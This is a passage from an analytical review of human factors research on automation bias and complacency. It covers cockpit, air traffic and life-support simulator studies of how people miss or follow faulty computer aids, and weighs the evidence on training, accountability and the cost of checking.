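The effect of rare failures on the gap between automated and manual work is less clear. Faults are just as rare for a person who monitors an engine by hand, and people are bad at watching for rare events with or without a computer. Thackray and Touchstone's unaided students took an average of 19.8 seconds to find a conflict in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second, with about a dozen same-altitude pairs of aircraft to find in each hour. If faults occurred once a year, manual detection might fall nearly as far as detection under automation. Thackray and Touchstone thought a definitive answer might require long field studies in which researchers planted occasional failures in real or highly realistic operations.

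### Studies since 2015

Parasuraman or a former co-author worked on most of the experiments described above, so independent replications would be valuable. Bagheri and Jamieson at the University of Toronto reported one in 2004. Merritt and colleagues cite this work, among other evidence, as evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when people get no explanation of the aid's behaviour.

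More recent studies have mostly tested related ideas instead of repeating the 1993 design. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, the aid became less reliable during the experiment without participants being told. People needed a larger drop before they judged that the aid was failing when it had started at 90% reliability than when it had started lower. This supports the view that a good early record makes people slow to notice a decline, although noticing a decline is a different task from catching a single fault.

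Two other studies found less support for the usual explanations. Gouraud and colleagues expected that more reliable automation would make people complacent, and that their minds would wander more as a result. Their 2018 paper, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, reports that mind wandering did not depend on reliability. They could easily have missed a modest effect, since they had only 16 participants, all volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory where the study took place.

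*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) followed up an earlier experiment on how quickly people resume manual control after highly automated work. In the earlier experiment, people took almost ten seconds longer for each one-point rise in their trust in the automation, at least if they were already fairly trusting. The new experiment found no effect of trust, but people who were more engaged in the task responded faster, which is consistent with their being less complacent. Together, these results weaken the case that misplaced trust is why busy people miss more faults under automation, though they don't challenge the finding that they do miss more.

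## Do warnings and recommendations from a computer lead people into error?

People do follow wrong warnings and instructions from a computer, even when contrary evidence is clearly visible. In Skitka's experiment with eighty students, those with a computer aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. But they got more right overall than the students without an aid, because the aid was wrong only 12 times in 100. Whether an aid does more harm than good therefore depends partly on how often it is wrong, and the experiment's results allow a rough estimate of the error rate at which the harm outweighs the benefit.

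The gauge-monitoring experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues could not have shown people obeying a wrong instruction, because their computer gave none.

### Electronic checklists

The first evidence predates the term "automation bias". Around 1990, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built two electronic checklists into a simulated airliner cockpit. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared them with a paper checklist. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand, while the other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked completed items itself. Twelve crews from a single large airline flew the simulator.

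Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied how crews handled an engine emergency. The checklist pointed towards shutting down the first engine, but the engine readings showed that this engine was recovering and that the second was more badly damaged. Among crews with the self-sensing checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper checklist.

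Those percentages probably come from very few crews. The emergency seems to have been part of the same set of simulated flights, and if the twelve crews were divided equally among the three checklists, the comparison is between three crews out of four and one out of four. If the type of checklist made no difference and four of those eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine anyway, chance would still produce a split at least this lopsided against the electronic checklist about a quarter of the time. The study gave the researchers a good reason to run larger experiments, but it is weak evidence by itself.

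Computers may have been only part of the problem. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews using a checklist with crews performing the steps from memory, as pilots do in some emergencies. They concluded that working from memory discourages people from gathering information, much as a self-sensing checklist does. Even without a computer, a crew can apparently skip the engine readings because a routine feels automatic.

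### What the term covers

By the mid-1990s Mosier and Skitka were calling the problem automation bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term for the errors themselves, as did the 1998 paper on the false engine fire. By 2000, in Skitka's *Automation bias and errors*, the term meant using the shortcut, and the errors were its consequences.

Only the later definition counts a pilot as biased for obeying a correct fire message without looking at the gauges. That definition is better for explaining behaviour, because the pilot does the same thing whether the message is true or false.

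Recent writers often use the term more loosely. Romeo and Conti describe it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition fits commission errors well but is awkward for omission errors, because an aid that has missed a problem recommends nothing. In philosophy, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes an account based on mental shortcuts from one based on too much trust. The distinction is useful because a person can take the shortcut without trusting the aid much, as Skitka's students seem to have done.

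### The false engine fire

The experiment behind the 1998 paper tested about 25 airline pilots who were used to glass cockpits. Each flew alone, with displays that Aviation Today describes as very similar to those of the Boeing 747-400. At several points the automation failed without an alert, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly. The pilots missed 55% of these failures.

An omission error rate of 55% is high for experienced professionals, but the experiment had no group flying the same route without the automation. Pilots flying a simulator alone might have made some of these errors anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how many the automation caused.

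The false fire message was the only test of commission errors, and every pilot shut the engine down. One message cannot establish how often pilots obey false warnings in general, and they might have been more suspicious of one about, say, a fuel imbalance. Pilots train to deal with engine fires promptly, a real fire can destroy the aircraft, and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. The pilots said afterwards that without other signs of fire it would be safer to leave the engine running, which counts against the idea that they had deliberately played safe. The small number of pilots is a lesser problem. When all of about 25 people do something, the true rate could be as low as about seven in eight, but that would still be alarming.

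In interviews afterwards, about 67% of the pilots said they remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. Mosier and colleagues called this phantom memory. The pilots may have filled in the scene from their knowledge of what an engine fire usually looks like, or they may have been justifying a decision they now had to explain.

Either explanation makes incident reports less useful for studying over-reliance, because a pilot who sincerely remembers checking a gauge will not report having failed to check it. Phantom memory also means that researchers cannot tell from the pilots' accounts whether they never looked at the other indicators in the simulator or looked and misread them. Mosier later argued that many, perhaps most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits are failures to notice that one indication does not fit the rest.

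### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Unlike the pilot study, the student experiment had a comparison group. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka's report to NASA gives the detailed numbers.

Each student completed eight simulated flights lasting 8 minutes 20 seconds, during which 100 events required a response. The aircraft passed 22 marked points on the map, a single gauge went into its red zone 56 times, and three gauges went red together 22 times, which the student had to clear with a separate reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing.

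Half of the students had the aid, which handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Each type of event had two of each kind of mistake. A wrong instruction might report a red gauge when the gauge was normal, or tell the student to press the wrong button when three gauges were red. By then the students had pressed the correct button for that event many times.

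Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, nine followed all six wrong instructions, nine followed five, and ten followed two or fewer, including only one who followed none.

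All of the aided students remembered afterwards from their instructions that the gauges were always accurate. They also underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of the instructions it gave by a similar amount. They steered no better than the other students and rated the work as equally difficult.

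Some of the students' attitudes did correlate with their errors. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors.

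The report's text and its table of correlations conflict on perceived reliability. According to the text, the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. In the table, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. The table is probably right. The questionnaire asked how often the aid had failed, so a high answer meant low perceived reliability, and the text seems to have this reversed. Even so, the correlation is poor evidence that distrust protects people from error, because a student who kept checking the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and so remembered more of them.

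The report also contains an error in its main result. Its discussion, and the catalogue abstract taken from it, give the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%. But those students missed an average of 2.44 events, which implies 59% and agrees with the 41% error rate in Aviation Today's account of the 1999 article. Since 65% is the rate at which students followed wrong instructions, someone may have confused the two figures. The statistical test of the missed events also appears to cover 64 students rather than 80, and the report doesn't explain why. Neither problem undermines the conclusion that the aid made students miss events, because the gap between 41% with the aid and 3% without it is so wide.

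Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings. The experiment cannot show this, because it compared students who had a computer aid with students who had no aid. A human assistant who called out most events correctly might have made students just as inattentive. The experiment had no comparison for commission errors, because students without an aid received no instructions from one. The same report describes written scenarios that presented a computer's advice alongside a gauge's reading, in which people showed no general preference for the computer.

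### How often can an aid be wrong?

On all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The abstract of the 1999 article says that the unaided students out-performed the aided ones, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

The means in the NASA report allow a rough estimate of how often such an aid can be wrong before it stops being worth having. Skitka and colleagues did not publish this estimate. The table splits the overall scores by what the aid did. The last figure for the unaided students is their total minus their other scores.

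| What the aid did | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +12.7 points |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −37.7 points |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | −65.3 points |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +5.0 points |

When the aid was right, it added 12.7 percentage points of accuracy per event. When it was wrong, it cost 51.5 points, averaging its two kinds of mistake. If *e* is the share of events on which the aid is wrong, the gains and losses balance when

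12.7 × (1 − *e*) = 51.5 × *e*

which gives *e* = 12.7 ÷ 64.2, or about 0.20. If people's habits stay the same, the aid therefore stops paying once it is wrong on about one event in five. In the experiment it was wrong on 12 events in 100, which is why it came out about five points ahead. An aid whose only mistakes were missed announcements could fail on about one event in four before it stopped paying, whereas one whose only mistakes were wrong instructions could fail on about one in six.

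This estimate is less exact than it looks because the events were not all marked the same way. On ordinary events a student had to press the correct button. On the six that the aid failed to announce, any response counted, because even a wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. That probably explains why the unaided students scored 97% on those six events and only 82% on the 88 ordinary ones, although the events were all alike to them. If they had scored 82% on all twelve events that the aid got wrong, and the aided students' scores had stayed the same, the limit would be about 27% instead of 20%. Stricter marking would also have lowered the aided students' scores, so the true limit is probably between the two.

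The limit also depends on the assumption that people's habits are fixed. People would probably check an aid more often if it were wrong on every fifth event, which would raise the limit. Several monitoring studies have found that people catch more of the failures of less reliable automation. Rein and colleagues' break-even estimate of about 65% reliability, compared with 80% here, is also consistent with this. But the studies they combined used other tasks, so the difference may not be due to habits.

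A much bigger problem with applying the figure to a cockpit is that the calculation gives every event the same weight. Pressing a button late for a point on the map counts as much as obeying a false alarm. If each mistake the aid caused did ten times as much harm as an ordinary slip, the aid would do more harm than it prevented once it was wrong on more than about one event in forty. Ten times may be far too low for a system that can prompt a pilot to shut down a healthy engine.

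### Holding people accountable

Mosier and Skitka next looked for ways to reduce the errors. They tried accountability first, because other psychologists had found that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. Mosier and colleagues reported two parallel studies in 1996, one of students and one of commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported much the same in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), apparently from the same work.

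The data from pilots do not fully support that title. In the engine-fire experiment, the researchers made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference. A difference appeared only when the researchers sorted the pilots afterwards by how accountable they said they had felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling a less conscientious pilot to feel accountable would achieve little. Pilots who had just noticed an automation error may also have been more willing to say they felt responsible for noticing such errors.

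In a further experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Airline pilots may have gained nothing from being held accountable because they already feel responsible for the aircraft, whereas students earning course credit do not. It is also possible that accountability helps pilots a little but a sample of 25 was too small to show it.

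### A second crew member, prompts and training

The early experiments tested people alone, but airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. In Skitka's next study, 144 students did a shorter version of the same task, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. The computer failed to make six announcements and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for watching the screen and also worked through a sheet of two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

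Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Across the study, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. This is surprising if two people watch independently. People working alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If each member of a pair had missed 31% independently of the other, both would have missed the same event only about one time in ten, and pairs would have averaged about 0.6 omission errors. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a large drop.

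Skitka had thought a second person might help but also knew of reasons why one might not. People often put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Skitka's co-pilots also had a competing task, and they could not do long multiplication and watch four gauges at the same time. Real co-pilots are busy too, but they have trained to cross-check each other and know what the instruments should show.

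The same study showed half of the students the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but this had no effect on either kind of error. In hindsight, the prompt had little chance of working. It appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so it did not indicate which ones to check. It also could not directly reduce omission errors, because it did not appear when the aid gave no instruction.

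Only training made a difference. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. They told a third group the same as the second, and also explained omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. None of the training reduced omission errors. The journal version of the study reports the same pattern.

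Training may have helped with only one kind of error because the two take different amounts of effort to catch. When the aid gives a wrong instruction about a gauge, the student knows which gauge to look at and can check it at a glance. To catch an event that the aid has missed, the student has to scan the whole screen all the time, which the aid seemed to make unnecessary. A student who resolves to check each instruction can manage it, but constant scanning is hard to keep up for half an hour, even with good intentions.

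Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They had just heard about the exact errors the experimenters were about to count, and the session ended soon afterwards. The benefit might have faded within days. Still, Skitka told Aviation Today in 2000 that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate step available.

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) reported the group's test of the same measures on professional airline crews in a simulator. Neither the training nor the prompts had any effect. Two-pilot crews still made both kinds of error and still had phantom memories of the false engine fire, although each pilot had a colleague who had seen the same displays. No pilots flew alone in this experiment, so the comparison with single pilots depends on the earlier study and is less secure than the comparison among students. The finding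 on training does not have this weakness, because trained and untrained crews took part in the same experiment. The students' improvement is therefore a poor basis for expecting a briefing on automation bias to make an airline crew less likely to obey a false warning.

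## Do people fail to check, disregard what they see, or use their time sensibly?

When people follow a computer's wrong advice, they have usually skipped some of the checks that would expose the error, or looked at the right readings without taking them in. Few knowingly disregard contrary evidence. It is harder to say whether they check too little, because checking takes time and it is sensible to spend less time checking a machine that rarely fails.

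### Effort, authority and responsibility

Mosier, Skitka and other psychologists proposed three explanations for automation bias. People may be saving effort, since accepting a message takes less thought than comparing gauges. They may defer to the computer as an authority because they believe it has more expertise than they do. Or they may treat it as a colleague who has taken over part of the job, and make less effort themselves, as people often do in groups.

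All three explanations predict errors when the aid is wrong, but their other predictions differ. If people are saving effort, they should check less when checking is laborious, but use contrary evidence once they see it. If they are deferring to authority, they should follow the computer even after seeing contrary evidence, and those with the highest opinion of it should make the most errors. If they have handed over responsibility, they should make more errors the more they feel that the job belongs to the machine, and fewer when someone holds them accountable.

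The eighty students in Skitka's study underrated the aid but still followed it, which gives the authority explanation little support. The responsibility explanation has more support, because students who said they had off-loaded responsibility made more errors. But a student who had stopped looking at the gauges to save effort might also have reported off-loading responsibility.

### Scenarios with both sources in plain view

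Skitka tested the authority explanation more directly by removing the need to look for contrary evidence. Three groups of students read scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. One group of 70 imagined flying a twin-engined airliner after hearing a loud bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varying between 50% and 90% and the nearest airport either close or far away.

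Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, meaning students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. Given how much the students varied, the true figure probably lies between about 46% and 55%, so a strong general preference for the computer is unlikely. Most students followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. The averages were also close to zero for 69 students who imagined a car with a possible engine fault (−0.01) and 61 who imagined running a nuclear reactor (0.04).

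The car and reactor scenarios did reveal a different bias, towards taking action. In these, one source indicated that action was needed while the other implied that nothing was wrong, and students leaned towards acting. About 68% of choices followed the computer when it indicated a reactor shutdown, and about 69% followed the gauges when they did. In the car scenario, students tended to pull over in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source reported the fault, but this preference disappeared in a dangerous one.

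A preference for action may therefore explain some of the obedience in the earlier experiments. Pilots had to act to follow the false engine-fire message, whereas the normal gauges indicated that no action was needed. Pilots might also have obeyed the same message from a human colleague.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they cut their analysis short, not because they discount what they find. The scenarios are good evidence that people do not prefer information from a computer just because of its source. They are weaker evidence about behavior in a cockpit, where the gauges are not labeled with their reliability and the pilot has other things to do. The students also read what the gauges showed in the text, so the scenarios could not detect someone looking at a gauge and failing to register the reading.

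### Where people look

Eye movements recorded in Metzger and Parasuraman's air traffic simulation provide some direct evidence that people look less. Controllers who missed the conflict that the aid failed to detect had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

However, putting the information where people are already looking does not solve the problem. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) overlaid the engine gauges on the joystick-tracking task, so anyone steering had the gauges in their line of sight. People still missed faults when the automation was supposed to catch them. This was a stricter test than moving the gauges to the centre of the screen, because it left almost no distance between the two tasks.

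Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported something similar in 2007 after tracking pilots' eyes in a flight simulator. Some pilots looked at the indicator that showed the automation's mode and still made an error about the mode. We cannot establish why from eye tracking alone, but they may not have taken in the label, or may have read it correctly without understanding what the aircraft would do in that mode.

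### The life-support simulator

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology found a way to record people's checks one at a time. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. It controlled the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A computer aid then raised an alarm and named the fault, and the student decided whether to order the matching repair. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

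Each tank level, flow rate and history graph stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. This let the computer log every reading a student opened. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings a person needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis. They scored checking as the percentage of these that the student opened between the alarm and the repair order.

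Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analysed results from 23 students, all of whom had been warned by the experimenters that the diagnostic aid could fail. During the test, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, failed to announce two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last, which 74% of the students followed. About four-fifths of those who followed it had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the rest had opened every one.

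Students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had already been checking less than those who caught it. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the others. This largely avoids the circularity that critics of "complacency" complain about, because the researchers measured poor checking before it had caused any error.

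The same experiment is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines in general. Half of the students had seen the aid miss two faults during training. Only 18% of them missed the first unannounced fault in the test, compared with 80% of the others, but they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the others did. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. The students apparently judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, although both came from the same aid. Each group had only about a dozen students, and the benefit of the training was brief, since the other students did nearly as well by the second unannounced fault.

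Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported two larger experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The first had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also recommended the steps to take, and the fourth had one that also carried out those steps once the student agreed. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, then got the nineteenth wrong.

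These students were fairly careful. While the aid was right, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings strictly needed to check it, and they skipped only slightly more when a diagnosis was harder to verify. Yet 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without one identified the fault correctly. Similar numbers followed the wrong diagnosis with each version of the aid (six, seven and five students). The aid was still useful overall, because students with it correctly diagnosed nearly all of the ordinary faults, compared with about 91% for those without it.

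Eleven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply fail to check. The proportion was lower in the 2008 experiment, but that experiment was small, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues looked at how long students spent on each reading for clues to whether they had understood the contrary readings and trusted the aid anyway. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent more time per reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it spent the same time as usual, as if the readings had not surprised them.

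Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". They compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The students still routinely clicked on the readings but no longer thought about the numbers.

The extra time may be a result of noticing the error rather than the cause, because anyone who notices a contradiction will probably stop to study it. The students who caught the error had also spent about as long per reading as the others while the aid was right, so a habit of reading slowly does not explain why they caught it.

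Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported the second experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They trained 88 students for about four hours to diagnose faults by hand, tested them on another day, and warned them always to cross-check the aid. The aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and how the values compared.

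Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had skipped readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one of the eleven described the contrary evidence accurately and followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

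People therefore rarely disregarded the evidence knowingly, which was also true in Skitka's scenarios. However, the evidence that people looked without seeing comes from only four people, and a faulty report can result from a lapse of memory as well as of attention. If the aid's diagnosis had been true, one would have expected a normal nitrogen flow. The three students may have taken in the real value and then remembered one that fitted the diagnosis, much as the pilots remembered signs of a fire that never appeared. In that case they did process the evidence, but the aid's message distorted their memory of it.

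### One model for complacency and automation bias

Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model that treats them as overlapping effects of how a person divides attention.

The model starts with a person's tendency to rely on the machine, which depends on their attitudes and on the machine's features, such as its reliability and consistency. Whether this tendency affects attention depends on the situation, especially how many other tasks the person has. A person whose attention has drifted may open fewer readings, or open them but think about them less. This does no visible harm while the automation works, but it can lead to an omission or commission error when the automation fails.

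Two feedback loops change this tendency over time. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they learn that the check was unnecessary and become a little more careless. When the automation visibly fails, they become more careful. This could explain why automation with a very good record is hard to supervise, and why people catch more faults when its performance varies.

The second life-support experiment tested both loops, and the evidence for the effect of failures is stronger. Half of the 88 students had seen the aid make one wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. If the early failure had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20. Among the students who worked with the aid for the full two hours, those who had seen it fail also kept checking more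 thoroughly, opening an average of 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92%. Their trust ratings slowly recovered over that time, but their checking did not become less thorough.

The experiment did not find that success makes people careless. Among students who had not seen an early failure, three of the 22 who had received 20 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who had received five. The difference could easily be chance, but the model predicts a difference in the opposite direction. Students' trust ratings rose as the aid kept succeeding, but their checking of the necessary readings did not clearly decline. Two hours may be too short to produce a habit that develops over months in a real workplace.

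Another result casts some doubt on the idea of a common cause. In the 2008 experiment, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had watched the system between alarms as closely as the others, and they made no more omission errors. If a general drift of attention caused both kinds of error, we would expect the same people to make both, although 23 students are too few to rule out a moderate link. The model could also fit many different results, because it allows personal, situational and technical factors to interact. There is better support for its more specific claim that most of these errors come from problems with attention rather than a deliberate preference for the computer.

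### Is it rational to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not by itself show complacency. A person with several tasks has to look away from each some of the time, so even a perfect supervisor will miss some faults. In a passage that Aerossurance reproduces, they wrote that calling the behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that researchers should first work out how often a person ought to check, and call someone complacent only if they check less often than that.

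In the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiment, each fault that the computer missed lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognized every fault they saw would catch a third of them, which is about what people caught when the computer's reliability stayed constant. Catching 82%, as people did when its reliability varied, would take a glance about every 12 seconds. The people who caught fewer faults may have been checking regularly, but not often enough to see every fault.

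How often someone should check depends on the costs. A check is worth making if

chance of failure × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes five seconds and missing a failure wastes two minutes. If the aid is wrong 12% of the time, like the one Skitka's students used, skipping the check loses an average of 0.12 × 120 = 14.4 seconds, so it makes sense to check. If the aid is wrong 0.1% of the time, skipping the check loses an average of only 0.12 seconds, so checking every message wastes time.

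If automation fails 12% of the time, a check is worthwhile when a missed failure would be more than about eight times as bad as the time lost to checking. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the missed failure would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad, which for a five-second check is equivalent to losing 83 minutes. Shutting down a healthy engine could easily be worse than that, so a pilot should still look at the gauges before acting on a fire message that is wrong only once in 1,000 times. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore justifies not checking when the stakes are low or checking is slow, but not when a glance could prevent an accident.

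The rule assumes that a check always exposes the failure. If people look at a reading but miss the failure half the time, each check is worth half as much, and the two thresholds double to about 17 and 2,000. A person who gains little from checking then has a reason to check less, although paying more attention to each reading would be a better remedy.

Optimal checking can be hard to define when someone has several tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation and found that the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. That conflicts with the simple rule above, which treats each check as a separate decision. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than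 they could have, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacent people should have become less efficient.

The life-support studies partly answer Moray and Inagaki. The researchers set a standard of sufficient checking in advance and compared each student's behaviour with it, so they did not have to infer poor checking from a missed fault. Many students who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked too little by that standard.

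A complete check, as the standard defines it, may not be worth the time. In the first of the 2012 experiments, opening two to four readings probably took between ten and twenty seconds. A wrong repair order wasted the 60 seconds the repair took plus the time needed to find the real fault, perhaps two minutes in total. The aid was wrong on one diagnosis in 19, so accepting every diagnosis unchecked would have wasted an average of about six seconds per fault. Judged on time alone, the students would have done better not to check.

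The students checked most of the necessary readings anyway, probably because the experimenters had told them to. A student who disobeyed was not necessarily irrational, particularly as participants received €70 for completing the study and a wrong repair would have harmed no one. If a wrong repair could have killed a crew, a full check would always have been worth the time. Laboratory studies have rarely given people a personal reason to care about a missed fault, so it is hard to tell from them whether people were careless or responding sensibly to low stakes.

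The 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis had already spent the time a check required, so saving time does not explain their mistake.

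## Do heavier workloads and harder tasks make over-reliance worse?

People catch fewer of an automated system's failures when they are doing other tasks at the same time. The evidence that harder tasks have the same effect is much weaker. In an experiment with 120 medical students, wrong computer alerts harmed prescribing about as much in short, simple cases as in long, complicated ones. People with almost nothing to do except supervise may miss as many failures as busy people do.

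### One failure in half an hour

In the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiments, people missed far more of the computer's failures when they had other tasks, but the computer failed at least twice every ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested 36 students with automation that failed only once in each 30-minute session.

Some students had three tasks at once, some had only the complex monitoring task, and the rest had a simple, dull monitoring task. Detection fell from 83% by hand to 58% under automation with three tasks, from 100% to 88% with the complex task alone, and from 83% to 42% with the simple task.

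The first two results fit the 1993 experiment, since adding competing tasks roughly doubled the drop, from 12 percentage points to 25. In the third, the students with the easiest job had the largest drop, 41 points, so more work does not always mean worse supervision. These students had no other task to distract them, so the most likely explanation is that they were bored and their attention wandered.

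It is unclear how much of that drop the automation caused. The manual figures came from a short practice block, when the students were fresh and had just learned what a fault looked like. Watching a dull display for half an hour for a single event would probably make people less alert even without a computer's help, as it did for Thackray and Touchstone's unaided students. A fair comparison would have needed a group that watched for one fault without automation for the full 30 minutes.

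The groups were also small, with 12 people each if Molloy and Parasuraman divided the students equally, so the gap between 58% and 42% could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people miss more failures during a simple task than when doing three tasks at once. It is better evidence that a simple task does not protect people from missing failures.

Airline pilots may resemble the students with the dull task during cruise, and those with three tasks when reprogramming the flight computer during an approach.

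Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, described complacency as something that happens when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. That description doesn't cover the students with the dull task. One could say that their vigilance lapsed instead, but an experimenter can't distinguish that from complacency by counting missed faults.

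More recently, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined how workload affected people's ability to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. People were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict for each point their workload rating rose above their own usual level. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. People who reported a higher workload than other participants did no worse, perhaps because people use rating scales differently.

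This result suggests that the same person copes less well when busier, but it doesn't show that busy people trust the machine too much. People were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their trust rose above its usual level. A high workload may leave people less able to step in. The workload ratings could also partly reflect the outcome, since someone struggling with a conflict will probably describe the session as demanding.

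### Displays that are harder to read

A person's job can be made harder by adding tasks or by making the automated process itself harder to monitor. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) did the second in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays for failures. According to Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the easier displays were gauges with the danger zone marked, so a person could see at a glance whether a pointer was in it. The harder ones showed raw numbers, and people had to remember the critical values for four different kinds of reading.

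People monitored the more demanding displays less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the system was more reliable. Bailey (2004) adds, in a doctoral dissertation on the same research (*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*), that performance on the demanding displays kept declining with experience. People who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, also monitored less well.

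Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that success makes people careless. The Berlin life-support experiments did not confirm that part of the model, but the decline with experience supports it. Bailey and Scerbo tested people over three sessions, which gave a habit more time to form. Boredom could also explain the decline, since people may tire of watching the same displays for three sessions whether or not they trust the automation.

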